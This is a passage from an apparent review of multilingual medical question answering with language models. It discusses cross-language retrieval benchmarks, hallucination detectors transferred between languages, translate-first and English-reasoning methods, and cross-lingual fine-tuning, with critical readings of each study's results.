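In the web experiment, English queries searched for English documents, so the model crossed languages only when it applied an English page to a Basque question. A real system would start with only the Basque question. The paper doesn't make clear whether the English queries came from the Basque or the English version of each case. If they came from the English version, the gains of 12 to 13 points depend on a perfect translation that a patient wouldn't have.

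In *MMed-Bench-IR*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how well search works when the question and the sources are in different languages. They machine-translated 340 English biomedical questions into five languages and used each version to search about 80,000 English passages. The benchmark scores only the search, so no model answers the questions.

The score, nDCG@10, rewards a system for putting relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. A relevant passage at position $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, so it earns 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. The total is then divided by the highest total possible:

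$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for a perfect ranking}}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the passage at position $i$ is relevant and 0 if not. Suppose that a question has at least ten relevant passages, so a perfect ranking earns 4.54. A system that puts relevant passages in first, second and fifth place earns 1 + 0.63 + 0.39 = 2.02, and its score is 0.44. One relevant passage in tenth place, and nothing else, gives 0.06.

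| Search system | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.518 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| SapBERT (biomedical, trained mainly on English) | 0.818 | 0.452 | 0.501 | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.056 |
| BGE-M3 (multilingual) with a reranker | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.860 | 0.715 | 0.772 |

SapBERT, an embedding model built for medical terms, scores 0.818 in English but 0.056 in Japanese. A system would score about the same if it found one relevant passage per question and ranked it last. SapBERT keeps roughly half its English score in Spanish and French, probably because many medical terms look alike in those languages and English. BGE-M3, an embedding model with no special medical training, scores higher than SapBERT even in English and drops far less in Japanese.

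Poor translation explains little of SapBERT's collapse. A language model audited the translated queries and judged that only 80% of the Japanese and 78% of the Chinese ones kept their clinical meaning, compared with all of the Spanish ones. But BGE-M3 still scored 0.772 on the same Japanese queries, and it might have come closer to its English score with better translations.

A hospital that tested its retrieval system only in English could therefore pick a search model that is nearly useless for Japanese questions. If the system gives the language model ten irrelevant English passages, the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the answers may be worse than with no retrieval. The exam gains and the search failures are compatible, because the exam study gave models pages found with an English query, while SapBERT had to find English passages from a Japanese query.

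Chirkova and colleagues measured both the search and the answers, so their experiment connects the two. They asked general-knowledge questions in the user's language and searched English Wikipedia with BGE-M3. They scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's three-letter sequences that it contained. The table compares Command-R's scores without retrieval, with the search results, and with passages known to be the right ones.

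| Question language | Without retrieval | With search results | With the right passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.4 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| French | 52.6 | 66.5 | 70.4 |
| Russian | 36.2 | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| Korean | 18.6 | 33.9 | 44.1 |

Retrieval raised the score by 12 points in English and 15 in Korean. A perfect search would have added 1 more point in English and about 10 more in Korean, bringing the Korean gain to 25. Retrieval can therefore help as much in another language as in English even when the search step works much less well there.

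*MKG-Rank* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by translating only the medical terms in a question into English. A language model picks out and translates the terms, a step missing from the English knowledge-graph system described earlier. MKG-Rank then looks them up in a large English-centred medical database. GPT-4o gained 7.5 points in Swahili, 8.1 in Korean and 15.2 in Chinese, but only 0.7 in Japanese, where it already scored 83.8%.

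Llama 3.1 70B gained 23 to 35 points, but it started at 33% in Korean. Because the scoring counted any answer that expressed uncertainty as wrong, some of the gain may come from the model expressing less uncertainty rather than from better knowledge. The only loss was for Qwen2.5-72B in Chinese, which fell 2.9 points from 84.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to interference from English medical knowledge. Without an English comparison, we can't tell from these figures whether the method transferred.

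In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) chose a different design for a maternal-health chatbot in India that takes questions in English, Hindi and Assamese. The chatbot searches with the user's original words to keep translation errors out of the search. It uses an English translation only for steps that need one, such as ranking the results and matching symptoms in the safety check.

Jha and colleagues' tests also show that a better ranking score does not guarantee better answers. On 100 synthetic questions, a general reranker put useful passages nearer the top than a medical one did. But a model judge rated the chatbot's answers to real questions as more correct and complete with the medical reranker, and they kept it. A benchmark like MMed-Bench-IR can reveal when a search fails outright, but small differences in its scores may not lead to similar differences in the answers.

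### Which language's sources to search

In 2024, Chirkova and colleagues compared English and local-language sources in 13 languages, using two sets of questions. The better source depended on where the questions came from. One set had questions written from English Wikipedia and translated into the other languages. On these questions, English articles led to higher scores than local-language ones in all twelve languages other than English. The English articles raised scores by an average of 14 points in those languages and by 12 points in English. In Japanese and Thai, local-language articles lowered scores by 2 to 3 points.

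The other set included questions asked by speakers of five languages, many of which were answered in the Wikipedia of the speaker's language. Articles in that language always helped more than English ones. In Arabic they added 18 points, compared with 5 for English articles. Searching both at once usually nearly matched or beat the better of the two.

The CasiMedicos questions were written in Spanish, but they are closer to the translated set because most of the medicine they test is the same everywhere. Questions about a country's own practice would favour local documents. An English web page is unlikely to say which malaria drugs Nigeria's guidelines rule out, or when a Swiss parent should go to the family doctor rather than an emergency centre. None of these medical experiments separated such questions from the rest, so the advantage of English documents may not hold for them.

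Ferrazzi and colleagues instead used local sources during training. For each of about 180,000 exam questions in English, Italian and Spanish, they retrieved the five most relevant sections from that language's medical Wikipedia. Qwen3-32B then used them to write out the reasoning that led to the correct answer. To isolate what Wikipedia contributed, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B twice, once on a sample of this reasoning and once on reasoning that Qwen had written without Wikipedia.

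Averaged over three sets of test questions, Wikipedia added 5.1 points in English, 1.7 in Italian and 0.4 in Spanish. The overall average is 2.4 points; the 3.3 points attributed to Wikipedia in the paper's text also include the benefit of training on all three languages together. English gained the most, the reverse of the CasiMedicos pattern. All three Wikipedia collections covered the same topics, but the English one contained more text, which may be why it helped more. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since each version used one model and one training run. This is particularly true in Spanish, where the results ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 4.1.

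## Detector experiments: training in one language and testing in another

A detector flags false answers rather than preventing them, as retrieval is meant to do. Researchers can train and test a detector in the same language, train it in English and test it in another language, or train it on several languages together. If a detector trained in English fails in Urdu, comparing it with one trained in Urdu helps to show whether it missed a detectable sign of falsehood.

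The question sets in these experiments cover geography, academic subjects, trivia, reading comprehension and common misconceptions, and none of the sets is medical. The two sets used in a study of English and Arabic include some health questions, but the study's main results don't separate them from the rest.

### Training a probe and comparing sampled answers

Researchers usually train a probe in four steps:

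1. They ask a model a few thousand questions and save its activations as it answers.
2. They compare each answer with a reference answer and label it true or false.
3. They adjust the probe's weights on most of these examples until false answers get higher scores than true ones.
4. They test the probe on the remaining examples.

The simplest probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, used a slightly larger probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units. It reads the model's last layer at the first token of the answer, so it can make a prediction before the model has finished answering.

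SelfCheckGPT needs no labelled examples. It samples several answers to a question and measures how well the model's main answer agrees with them. Datta and colleagues used a version that compares words. The model gives its main answer at temperature zero and 20 more at a higher temperature. Word frequencies in the 20 samples then give each word of the main answer a probability, and the score is

$$1 - (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

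where $p_1$ to $p_n$ are those probabilities. A higher score means less agreement, although the paper describes it the other way round.

One question asks for the capital of Irion County, Texas. Llama 70B correctly answered "Mertzon" in English but gave "Albemarle" in Hindi. Suppose 18 of the 20 English samples also give Mertzon, but only 5 of the 20 Hindi samples give Albemarle. The scores are 1 − 18/20 = 0.10 for English and 1 − 5/20 = 0.75 for Hindi, so the Hindi answer looks far more suspect.

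Matching words can make a model look uncertain when it gives the same correct answer with different spellings of a foreign name. "Kingstown", for example, has at least two spellings in Bengali. Semantic entropy should help because it groups answers by meaning. Datta and colleagues grouped them with a multilingual embedding model, so they didn't need a second language model that can judge entailment in Urdu.

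### Detection within one language

Datta and colleagues built about 7,400 questions on capitals, countries and official languages, and used GPT-4o-mini to translate them into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They added about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from science and humanities exams, which were not available in Urdu. Four Mistral and Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, wrote their own answers in each language.

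The table gives averages over the four models for the questions on capitals. AUROC is on a scale from 0 to 100, where guessing scores 50.

| Capitals | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC, probe trained in the same language | 80 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| AUROC, probe trained in English | 80 | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
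| AUROC, probe trained on all five languages | 78 | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |
| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT | 74 | 70 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 71 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 59 |

The models gave far fewer correct answers in Bengali and Urdu than in English, but the AUROC of probes trained in those languages was only 9 or 10 points lower. The contrast was larger on the other two sets of factual questions. On questions about countries, accuracy fell from 78% in English to 28% in Bengali, while AUROC was 83 in both. On questions about official languages, the Urdu probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the English one (86 against 84), although the models' accuracy was less than half as high in Urdu.

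Labelling errors exaggerate the fall in accuracy. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer. Datta and colleagues checked this rule by hand on 50 of Llama 70B's answers in each setting. On capitals, the rule mislabelled 10% of the English answers and 18% to 20% of those in the other languages. Most of the mislabelled answers outside English were correct but spelled differently from the reference. Llama 70B's accuracy on capitals in Bengali may therefore be nearer 50% than the reported 37%. The same errors probably lower the measured AUROC.

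Some of the AUROC figures are also based on very few correct answers. Mistral 7B got only 5% of the country questions right in Bengali, which leaves about 25 correct answers in a test set of 500. Across 20 random splits of the data, the Bengali AUROC varied by 6.6 points, compared with 1.5 in English.

### How much less detection falls than accuracy

Datta and colleagues summarize the contrast with a ratio:

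$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{|\text{accuracy in English} - \text{accuracy in the other language}|}{|\text{AUROC in English} - \text{AUROC in the other language}|}\right)$$

They tested two versions of the probe. The table above uses the one that reads the output of the model's attention layers, and the other reads its fully connected layers. With the second version, Llama 70B's accuracy on capitals falls from 86 in English to 37 in Bengali, and the AUROC falls from 80 to 69. The ratio is

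$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{86-37}{80-69}\right) = \log_{10}\left(\frac{49}{11}\right) \approx 0.65$$

so accuracy falls about 4.5 times as far as AUROC.

That comparison overstates the detector's advantage, because a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50, while a model that can't name any capitals has an accuracy close to 0. The AUROC falls from 30 points above 50 to 19, a loss of 37%, while accuracy falls by 57%. Accuracy still falls more, but its proportional loss is only about 1.5 times the detector's.

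On the exam questions, even this advantage mostly disappears. Average accuracy on science questions fell from 61% in English to 42% in Bengali, losing about half of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The AUROC fell from 77 to 64, also losing about half of its margin over the chance level of 50. The humanities results are similar.

The ratio also does not reflect the direction of each change. On country questions, all four models' AUROCs were 4 to 8 points higher in German than in English, but the formula treats these improvements the same way as losses.

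Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is more stable because a detector chooses between two options, whereas a model chooses each token from a large vocabulary. To support this, they measured how spread out each one's probabilities were. For Mistral 24B, the entropy of the first answer token on capitals rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. The entropy of the probe's verdicts on the same model's country answers barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.34. But low entropy shows only that a probe is confident. A probe that called every answer false would also have low entropy, and it would usually be right when 95% of answers are false.

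### English-trained and pooled probes

English-trained probes did much worse. On capitals, their AUROC fell by 22% in German, 32% in Hindi, 30% in Bengali and 35% in Urdu. These percentages understate the loss, because an AUROC of 52 in Urdu is barely better than guessing. A probe trained on Urdu answers reached 70, so the Urdu activations contained a usable sign of falsehood that the English-trained probe did not detect.

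The problem isn't limited to low-resource languages. On country questions, an English-trained probe scored 62 in German, while a German-trained one scored 88.

On the exam questions, by contrast, English-trained probes scored only 2 to 7 points lower than probes trained in the test language, possibly because the models answered these questions with a letter from A to D in every language. The probe uses activations from the first token of the answer, so its inputs were probably more similar across languages than when the answer was a name in Bengali script. If so, testing an English-trained detector on a multiple-choice medical exam in another language could make it look safer than it would be on a patient's open-ended question.

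On the questions about capitals, training one probe on all five languages brought the scores back to within 3 points of same-language training. But the pooled data included about 2,000 labelled answers per language for each set of factual questions, as many as the same-language probes had, so the result shows that one probe can work in five languages but doesn't show that it needs less data in each. Training on four languages and testing on the fifth would show whether a pooled probe works in a language it wasn't trained on.

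When there are no labelled answers in the user's language, comparing sampled answers may work better than using a probe trained in English. On all three sets of factual questions, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which compare sampled answers, beat the English-trained attention probe in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Datta and colleagues conclude that probes outperform both methods in every language, but the probes in that comparison were trained on data in the test language. On the exam questions, however, the English-trained probes did better in Bengali, scoring 60 to 62 against 53 to 56 for the sampling methods.

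The SelfCheckGPT results are less stable than the paper's text suggests. According to the paper, changing the number of samples hardly affected AUROC, with a spread below one point. That is true for Llama 8B on factual questions. For Mistral 7B on English capitals, however, AUROC averaged 58 over runs with 10, 15 and 20 samples, with a spread of 14 points, while the main result was 71.

### Shifts in scale and changes in direction

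A probe can fail in a new language because all the activations have shifted or because true and false answers now differ in another way. Suppose that a change from English to Urdu adds the same amount, $c$, to the activations for every answer. The simple probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + c) + b = s + w \cdot c$$

Every score moves by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, and only the cut-off needs to change.

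Datta and colleagues illustrate a more serious failure with invented numbers. In English, false answers have values around −5 and true answers around 5, but in Urdu, false answers have values around 10 and true answers around −10. A probe trained in either language could separate true from false answers almost perfectly in that language, but one trained in English would get nearly every Urdu answer wrong. Its AUROC on Urdu would be close to 0, and reversing its verdicts would make nearly all of them correct.

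Their actual results mostly lie between these cases. An AUROC near 50 means that the English-trained probe ranks answers about as well as chance, so changing the cut-off or reversing the ranking wouldn't help much. A change of scale could still explain these results. A probe with a hidden layer can also rank answers badly after a large shift, because its units respond differently to values outside the training range.

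### English and Arabic, with separate normalization

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tried to remove differences in scale before testing whether a detector transferred. They used GPT-4o to translate TruthfulQA, a set of English questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, into Arabic, then corrected the translations and kept 772 matched questions. They also used HalluScore, which has 827 questions originally written in Arabic and covers science, history, health and culture.

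Six models with up to 14 billion parameters wrote their own answers in each language. GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with a bilingual human annotator on 91% of 180 sampled answers. Its instructions were to count "I don't know" as correct, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing when a model declined to answer.

The detector is a small network. Its inputs are measures of how much the activations and attention patterns change from layer to layer, and statistics on the model's token probabilities. It doesn't use the raw activations. The table gives the average AUROC over six training runs.

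| Trained on | Tested on | ALLaM | SILMA | Phi-4-mini | Ministral | Qwen2.5 | Aya | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 69.9 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 71.9 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 57.3 | 43.9 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 59.7 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| HalluScore (Arabic) | English TruthfulQA | 61.5 | 55.8 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 58.8 |
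| Arabic TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 64.7 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 79.4 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 43.3 | 78.0 | 63.4 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 62.6 |
| HalluScore (Arabic) | Arabic TruthfulQA | 44.4 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| HalluScore (Arabic) | HalluScore (Arabic) | 63.6 | 63.2 | 57.0 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 68.1 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore (Arabic) | 54.5 | 65.7 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 86.5 | 69.9 |
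| English TruthfulQA | HalluScore (Arabic) | 57.7 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 75.6 | 65.0 |

When only the language changed, scores fell by an average of 12 points for detectors trained in English and tested in Arabic, and by 13 points for the reverse. Phi-4-mini is an exception to Alansari and colleagues' statement that this change always reduced performance. On Arabic TruthfulQA, its English-trained detector scored 78.0 and its Arabic-trained one 77.6.

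Scores fell less when only the questions changed. On Arabic TruthfulQA, detectors trained on HalluScore lost 7 points on average. On HalluScore, detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA scored 2 points higher than those trained on HalluScore itself. The authors suggest that HalluScore's questions are more ambiguous, so a detector learns a cleaner rule from TruthfulQA.

Chance could also explain much of that improvement. The paper's F1 scores imply that Phi-4-mini answered only 9 of the 206 HalluScore test questions correctly and that Aya answered 12 correctly. With so few correct answers, the standard error of Phi-4-mini's AUROC is roughly 7 to 10 points, so its apparent gain of 15 points is weak evidence of a real improvement.

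SILMA's results show that a signal can transfer even when the full detector fails. Its English-trained detector scored 43.3 in Arabic, worse than guessing. When Alansari and colleagues used only the layer-activation features, the score fell to 32.4, so reversing the predictions would have given 67.6. This resembles the reversal in Datta and colleagues' invented example. With only the attention and token-probability features, the score was 75.3, close to the 78.9 of the full Arabic-trained detector. However, a user would need some labelled Arabic answers to know which features to drop. No combination of features worked well for ALLaM.

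Alansari and colleagues normalized the features separately in each language because token probabilities tend to be lower and more spread out in Arabic. For each feature, the method ranks the values within each language and maps the ranks onto a standard bell curve. The median in each language becomes zero, even if the English and Arabic medians were far apart before.

The normalization step needs Arabic answers but no labels. In the experiment, it used all the Arabic test answers at once. A patient asking a single question wouldn't provide such a batch. A hospital could create one by running the model on a few hundred Arabic questions, but future questions would have to resemble those. The main results don't include a run without normalization, so they can't show how much it contributed to the transfer.

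### Translated answers that keep their English labels

A detector can also look at answers that the model didn't write. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) starts with English questions that have answers labelled true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated them into French, Bangla (Bengali) and Amharic, and each translated answer kept its English label. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B then processed the questions and answers, and an ensemble of classifiers received measurements from up to 32 layers.

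The AUROC was about 98 in English, 95 to 96 in French, 86 to 89 in Bangla and 73 to 79 in Amharic. The best competing method scored 53 to 62 in Amharic. These results suggest that the activations of Mistral and Llama 2 contain some information about falsehood in Amharic, even though the models were trained on little Amharic text.

This design has the advantage of testing the same errors in every language, but it can't show how well the detector would catch the errors that a model makes when it writes in Amharic. Researchers can translate the answer that blames pneumonia on cold air into Amharic and test whether a model's activations distinguish it from a true answer. If asked the question in Amharic, though, the same model might invent a drug name, switch to English or write something unintelligible. A detector that recognizes the translated misconception could still miss all of those errors.

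Translation can also make a label wrong by correcting a false answer or making a true one false, as Google Translate did with "basal cells" in the Arabic exam question. Alvi and colleagues checked 100 items per language in each dataset and found 96% of the translations accurate. The three authors, all native Bangla speakers, checked the Bangla translations directly. For French and Amharic, they translated the text back into English, which can hide errors.

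In the trivia data, the true answers came from the original dataset and the false ones from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. A classifier might therefore learn to distinguish the dataset's answers from Gemma's by their writing style. That could help explain the near-perfect English score, and translation would blur these differences.

The paper doesn't clearly say which languages the detector was trained on. It describes the method as working without "language-specific fine-tuning", but that phrase may refer to just the language model, which the team left unchanged. The Amharic score may come from a detector trained on Amharic examples, so it isn't evidence that an English-trained detector works in Amharic.

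### Mixed Hindi and English

Many bilingual people in India mix Hindi and English within a sentence, a style known as Hinglish. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested whether probes trained on only Hindi or only English work on Hinglish. The data were 2,242 Hindi reading-comprehension questions with their passages, 1,190 matching English ones and 2,242 artificial Hinglish ones. Singh made the Hinglish items from the Hindi text by replacing content words with English words from a dictionary, aiming to replace 40% of them.

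Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote their own answers. On the Hinglish answers, probes trained on English reached an AUROC of 88 to 94, and probes trained on Hindi reached 94 to 99. Singh concludes that probes still detect falsehood well when languages are mixed, and that Hindi is the better training language.

The Hindi result is easier to achieve than it appears, because the probes had already seen nearly the same questions and passages in training. Singh trained them on all the Hindi items and tested them on Hinglish versions of the same items. The English items overlap with only about half of the Hinglish ones, which could give Hindi training an advantage unrelated to language.

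The labels themselves may be unreliable, because an answer counted as faithful only if enough of its words matched the reference answer. By that measure, Llama 3.1 was faithful on 86% of English questions and 24% of Hinglish ones, and Qwen2.5 on 82% and 6%. Mistral's rate in Hindi and Hinglish was below 1%, or at most 22 answers out of 2,242. Mistral may often have answered in English or worded a correct answer differently from the reference, since it seems unlikely that it misread almost every passage.

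If so, the probes may partly detect whether an answer is in the expected language. This would also explain why English-trained probes unexpectedly scored lower on English answers, at only 77 to 84, than on Hinglish ones. Llama's results are the most useful because it had hundreds of faithful Hinglish answers. Its English-trained probes scored 90 to 92 and its Hindi-trained ones 95 to 96, but these figures depend on the same labels. Native speakers' judgments on a sample would show whether the probes were detecting false answers.

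### Choosing a cut-off in a new language

Normalizing detector scores separately in each language can make an English cut-off unsuitable when the model errs more often in the new language. The F1 scores from Alansari and colleagues imply that about 65% of Phi-4-mini's English TruthfulQA answers were false, compared with 96% on HalluScore. Suppose a detector flags the most suspect 65% of answers in English. After separate normalization, the same cut-off would also flag roughly 65% on HalluScore, so the detector would miss about a third of the false answers even if it ranked the answers perfectly.

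Something similar seems to have happened in their experiment. On HalluScore, Phi-4-mini's English-trained detector had a higher AUROC than the one trained on HalluScore (63.6 against 57.0) but a lower F1 score (85.7 against 97.8). An F1 score of 85.7 means the English-trained detector missed nearly a quarter of the false answers. The HalluScore-trained detector got its higher F1 score by flagging everything, which would be useless in practice.

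Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, built a detector in the style of SelfCheckGPT that marks the false parts of an answer. They tested it on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages and tuned its cut-off separately for the ten languages in which they had labelled examples. The best cut-off was 0.5 in English and Swedish, 0.7 in Italian and 0.6 in the other seven. Some of these differences may be noise, because there were only 50 labelled examples per language.

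There were no tuning examples in Basque, Catalan, Czech or Farsi, so the detector used estimated settings. Its scores still correlated with human judgments at 0.24 to 0.36 in these languages, compared with 0.21 in English. The questions differed between languages, so the higher correlations don't show that the detector works better in these languages than in English. The results do suggest that a sampling detector can be usable in a new language without a cut-off tuned for that language, but with correlations this low it would still make many mistakes.

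## Prompting, fine-tuning and steering experiments in other languages

Detectors identify false answers without correcting them. Other methods try to produce better answers by changing the prompt or the model. Many of these methods rely on English because most models perform best in it.

### Translating the question into English first

Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on eye medicine in *Multi-OphthaLingua*. Ophthalmologists wrote multiple-choice questions in Portuguese and translated them by hand into English, Spanish, French, Filipino, Hindi and Mandarin. Six models answered the questions directly, and the team then tried three ways to improve GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One was a web search, and another had the model translate the question into English and reason step by step in English.

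The third was CLARA, a pipeline that adds checking and retrieval to translation:

1. The model translates the question into English.
2. A second prompt rates how certain the model is about the translation and about the medicine.
3. The system looks up the doubtful parts in PubMed abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia, and explains jargon with an ophthalmology dictionary.
4. Another prompt throws out useless documents and starts a web search if too little is left, for up to five rounds.
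5. If that fails too, the system rewrites the question and tries again.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it answered directly and the points each method added.

| Language | Direct answer | Web search | Translation | CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4% | 5.5 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Spanish | 65.2% | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| French | 62.8% | 1.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Portuguese | 61.6% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
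| Mandarin | 52.4% | 1.9 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| Filipino | 51.8% | 5.0 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| Hindi | 50.6% | 9.2 | 14.7 | 17.8 |

Translation and CLARA helped most in the three weakest languages, and translation alone accounted for most of CLARA's gain there. Once GPT-4 had translated the question, a web search added at most half a point.

The "translation" condition added 6 points even in English, where there was nothing to translate, so something else about it must have helped, perhaps the wording of the prompt. If that helped equally in every language, translation itself added 8 or 9 points in Mandarin and Hindi and about 4 in Filipino, and lowered the score by about 4 in Spanish. These estimates are also uncertain because the paper gives GPT-4's direct score in English as 63.4% in one place and 66.4% in another.

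Each language was also probably tested on only about 164 questions. The paper reports a total of 1,184, but GPT-4's direct scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 164, roughly a seventh of that total. With so few questions, a single score has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. The gains in Mandarin and Hindi are unlikely to be chance, but the ones in Spanish and French could be.

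GPT-3.5 also gained more from CLARA in the other six languages (10 to 16 points) than in English (7 points). Web search lowered its English score by 5 points.

Translation can lose information that the model needs. The Filipino word *namamaga* means both "swollen" and "inflamed", but GPT-3.5 always interpreted it as "swollen". This could mislead a doctor who suspects uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. A model that translates first has to pick one meaning before it reasons about the case.

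*CulturALL* (2026) reports that translation into English lowered a model's accuracy on non-medical tasks set in particular cultures. The model got 36.4% right from the translations, 8 points less than from the original wording. Translating first may therefore work better for questions about the retina than for questions about local remedies.

### Reasoning in English

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, measured what this adds in two languages. They translated ten sets of English medical questions into Swedish and scored models on 9,733 matched items. For the six open models that can answer with or without reasoning, the averages were:

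| | English | Swedish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.2% | 60.0% | 6.2 |
| With reasoning | 70.8% | 69.1% | 1.7 |
| Gain | 4.6 | 9.2 | |

Reasoning improved scores twice as much in Swedish as in English. It also removed a larger share of the errors in Swedish (23% against 14%), and all six models gained more in Swedish. With this many questions, chance is not a plausible explanation. In the vaccine study, by contrast, the step-by-step prompt lowered the Spanish score by 20 points, perhaps because reasoning was an added instruction in that study and is a built-in mode in these six models.

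Five of the six models reasoned in English even when the question was in Swedish, and nearly always began by restating the question, in effect translating it without being instructed to. Ferrazzi and colleagues found that three medical reasoning models also reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, unless prompted otherwise.

The sixth model, Qwen3.8-27B, reasoned in Swedish and kept the largest gap, 2.7 points. But its gap was close to the other models' on the questions it answered validly in both languages, so the result may not support reasoning in English.

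Molavi and colleagues got better evidence by fine-tuning two small models on a larger model's worked solutions to Swedish questions. In one version the reasoning was in English, and in the other the larger model had rewritten it in Swedish. The models trained on English reasoning scored 49.8% and 44.5% in Swedish, and those trained on Swedish reasoning scored 44.3% and 39.0%. Mistakes in the rewriting may explain some of the difference, so the result doesn't prove that English is the better language to reason in.

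*Med-CoReasoner* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has the model reason through the question separately in its original language and in English translation, then reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of medical concepts. The system merges the chains, retrieves passages from medical manuals in both languages, and writes the final answer.

With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy in Swahili from 76.1% to 81.5% on one benchmark and from 61.9% to 69.1% on another. The gains in Italian were only about 2 points. Step-by-step reasoning with ordinary retrieval reached 77.9% and 65.6% in Swahili, so at least half of the improvement there seems to come from something other than documents. The results don't include English, so these gains can't be compared with gains in English. Qwen3-30B didn't benefit in Swahili on the first benchmark, scoring 51.0% without the method and 50.8% with it.

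Gao and colleagues wanted the second chain to contribute local medical knowledge. But their merging rule adds a local concept only if it is similar enough to one already in the English chain. The rule would therefore tend to leave out practices with no English counterpart, which are the kind of knowledge they wanted.

### Fine-tuning in English and hoping it carries over

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions in English mostly followed them in other languages too. Their main model, Llama 2 13B, usually answered French, Portuguese and Russian requests fluently and in the right language, but its answers were less accurate than in English. Human raters gave them an average of 1.46 out of 2 for factual accuracy, compared with 1.80 in English. For example, the model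 explained the rules of American sports well in English but often made them up in the other languages.

Adding translated training examples did not help (1.24), and neither did starting from a model with more multilingual training. The raters read answers to only 30 requests per language, so small differences between versions mean little. The study also has no scores from before the fine-tuning, so it can't show whether training in English widened the gap or left it unchanged.

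The Swedish study, by Molavi and colleagues, does report those scores. After training on English worked solutions alone, one of its two small models scored higher in Swedish and the other scored lower.

| Training | LFM2.5-1.2B, English | LFM2.5-1.2B, Swedish | EuroLLM-1.7B, English | EuroLLM-1.7B, Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% |
| English solutions | 49.0% | 14.5% | 43.2% | 39.4% |
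| Solutions to Swedish questions | 50.1% | 49.8% | 44.3% | 44.5% |
| Both | 50.5% | 52.0% | 41.9% | 44.5% |

EuroLLM's original training included Swedish, and most of the benefit carried over to that language. LFM2.5, a general model, improved by 12 points in English but got worse in Swedish because more than half of its Swedish answers never finished. Its typical Swedish response ran to over 11,000 tokens. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so this loss, like part of the loss in Hausa, came from failures to answer and not from more false statements.

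The gap between languages can shrink because English accuracy falls. Training LFM2.5 on Swedish questions with only the correct option and no reasoning eliminated the gap, mostly by lowering English accuracy from 36.3% to 27.4%. Swedish accuracy rose only from 23.8% to 27.8%.

The gains from worked solutions also hold on questions originally written in Swedish. On 3,172 questions from the Swedish licensing test for foreign doctors, LFM2.5's score rose from 21.3% to 64.8% after training in both languages.

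### CCL-XCoT and chain-of-verification

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, designed a training method for carrying facts from English into other languages. In its first stage, the model continues its ordinary training on text while also learning to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. It sees a batch of sentence pairs, and for each English sentence $s_i$ with translation $t_i$ the training lowers

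$$-\ln \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(s_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(s_i, t_j)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the similarity between the model's representations of two sentences, the sum runs over all the translations in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant. A matching term runs from the translation back to English.

Suppose a batch has three translations, with similarities of 0.8 for the right one and 0.3 and 0.1 for the others, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The fraction is then 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. The model trains first on 100,000 sentence pairs per language and then on 10,000 pairs of paragraphs.

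The second stage, called XCoT, fine-tunes the model to reason in English, write a short English answer, and then give the answer in the user's language.

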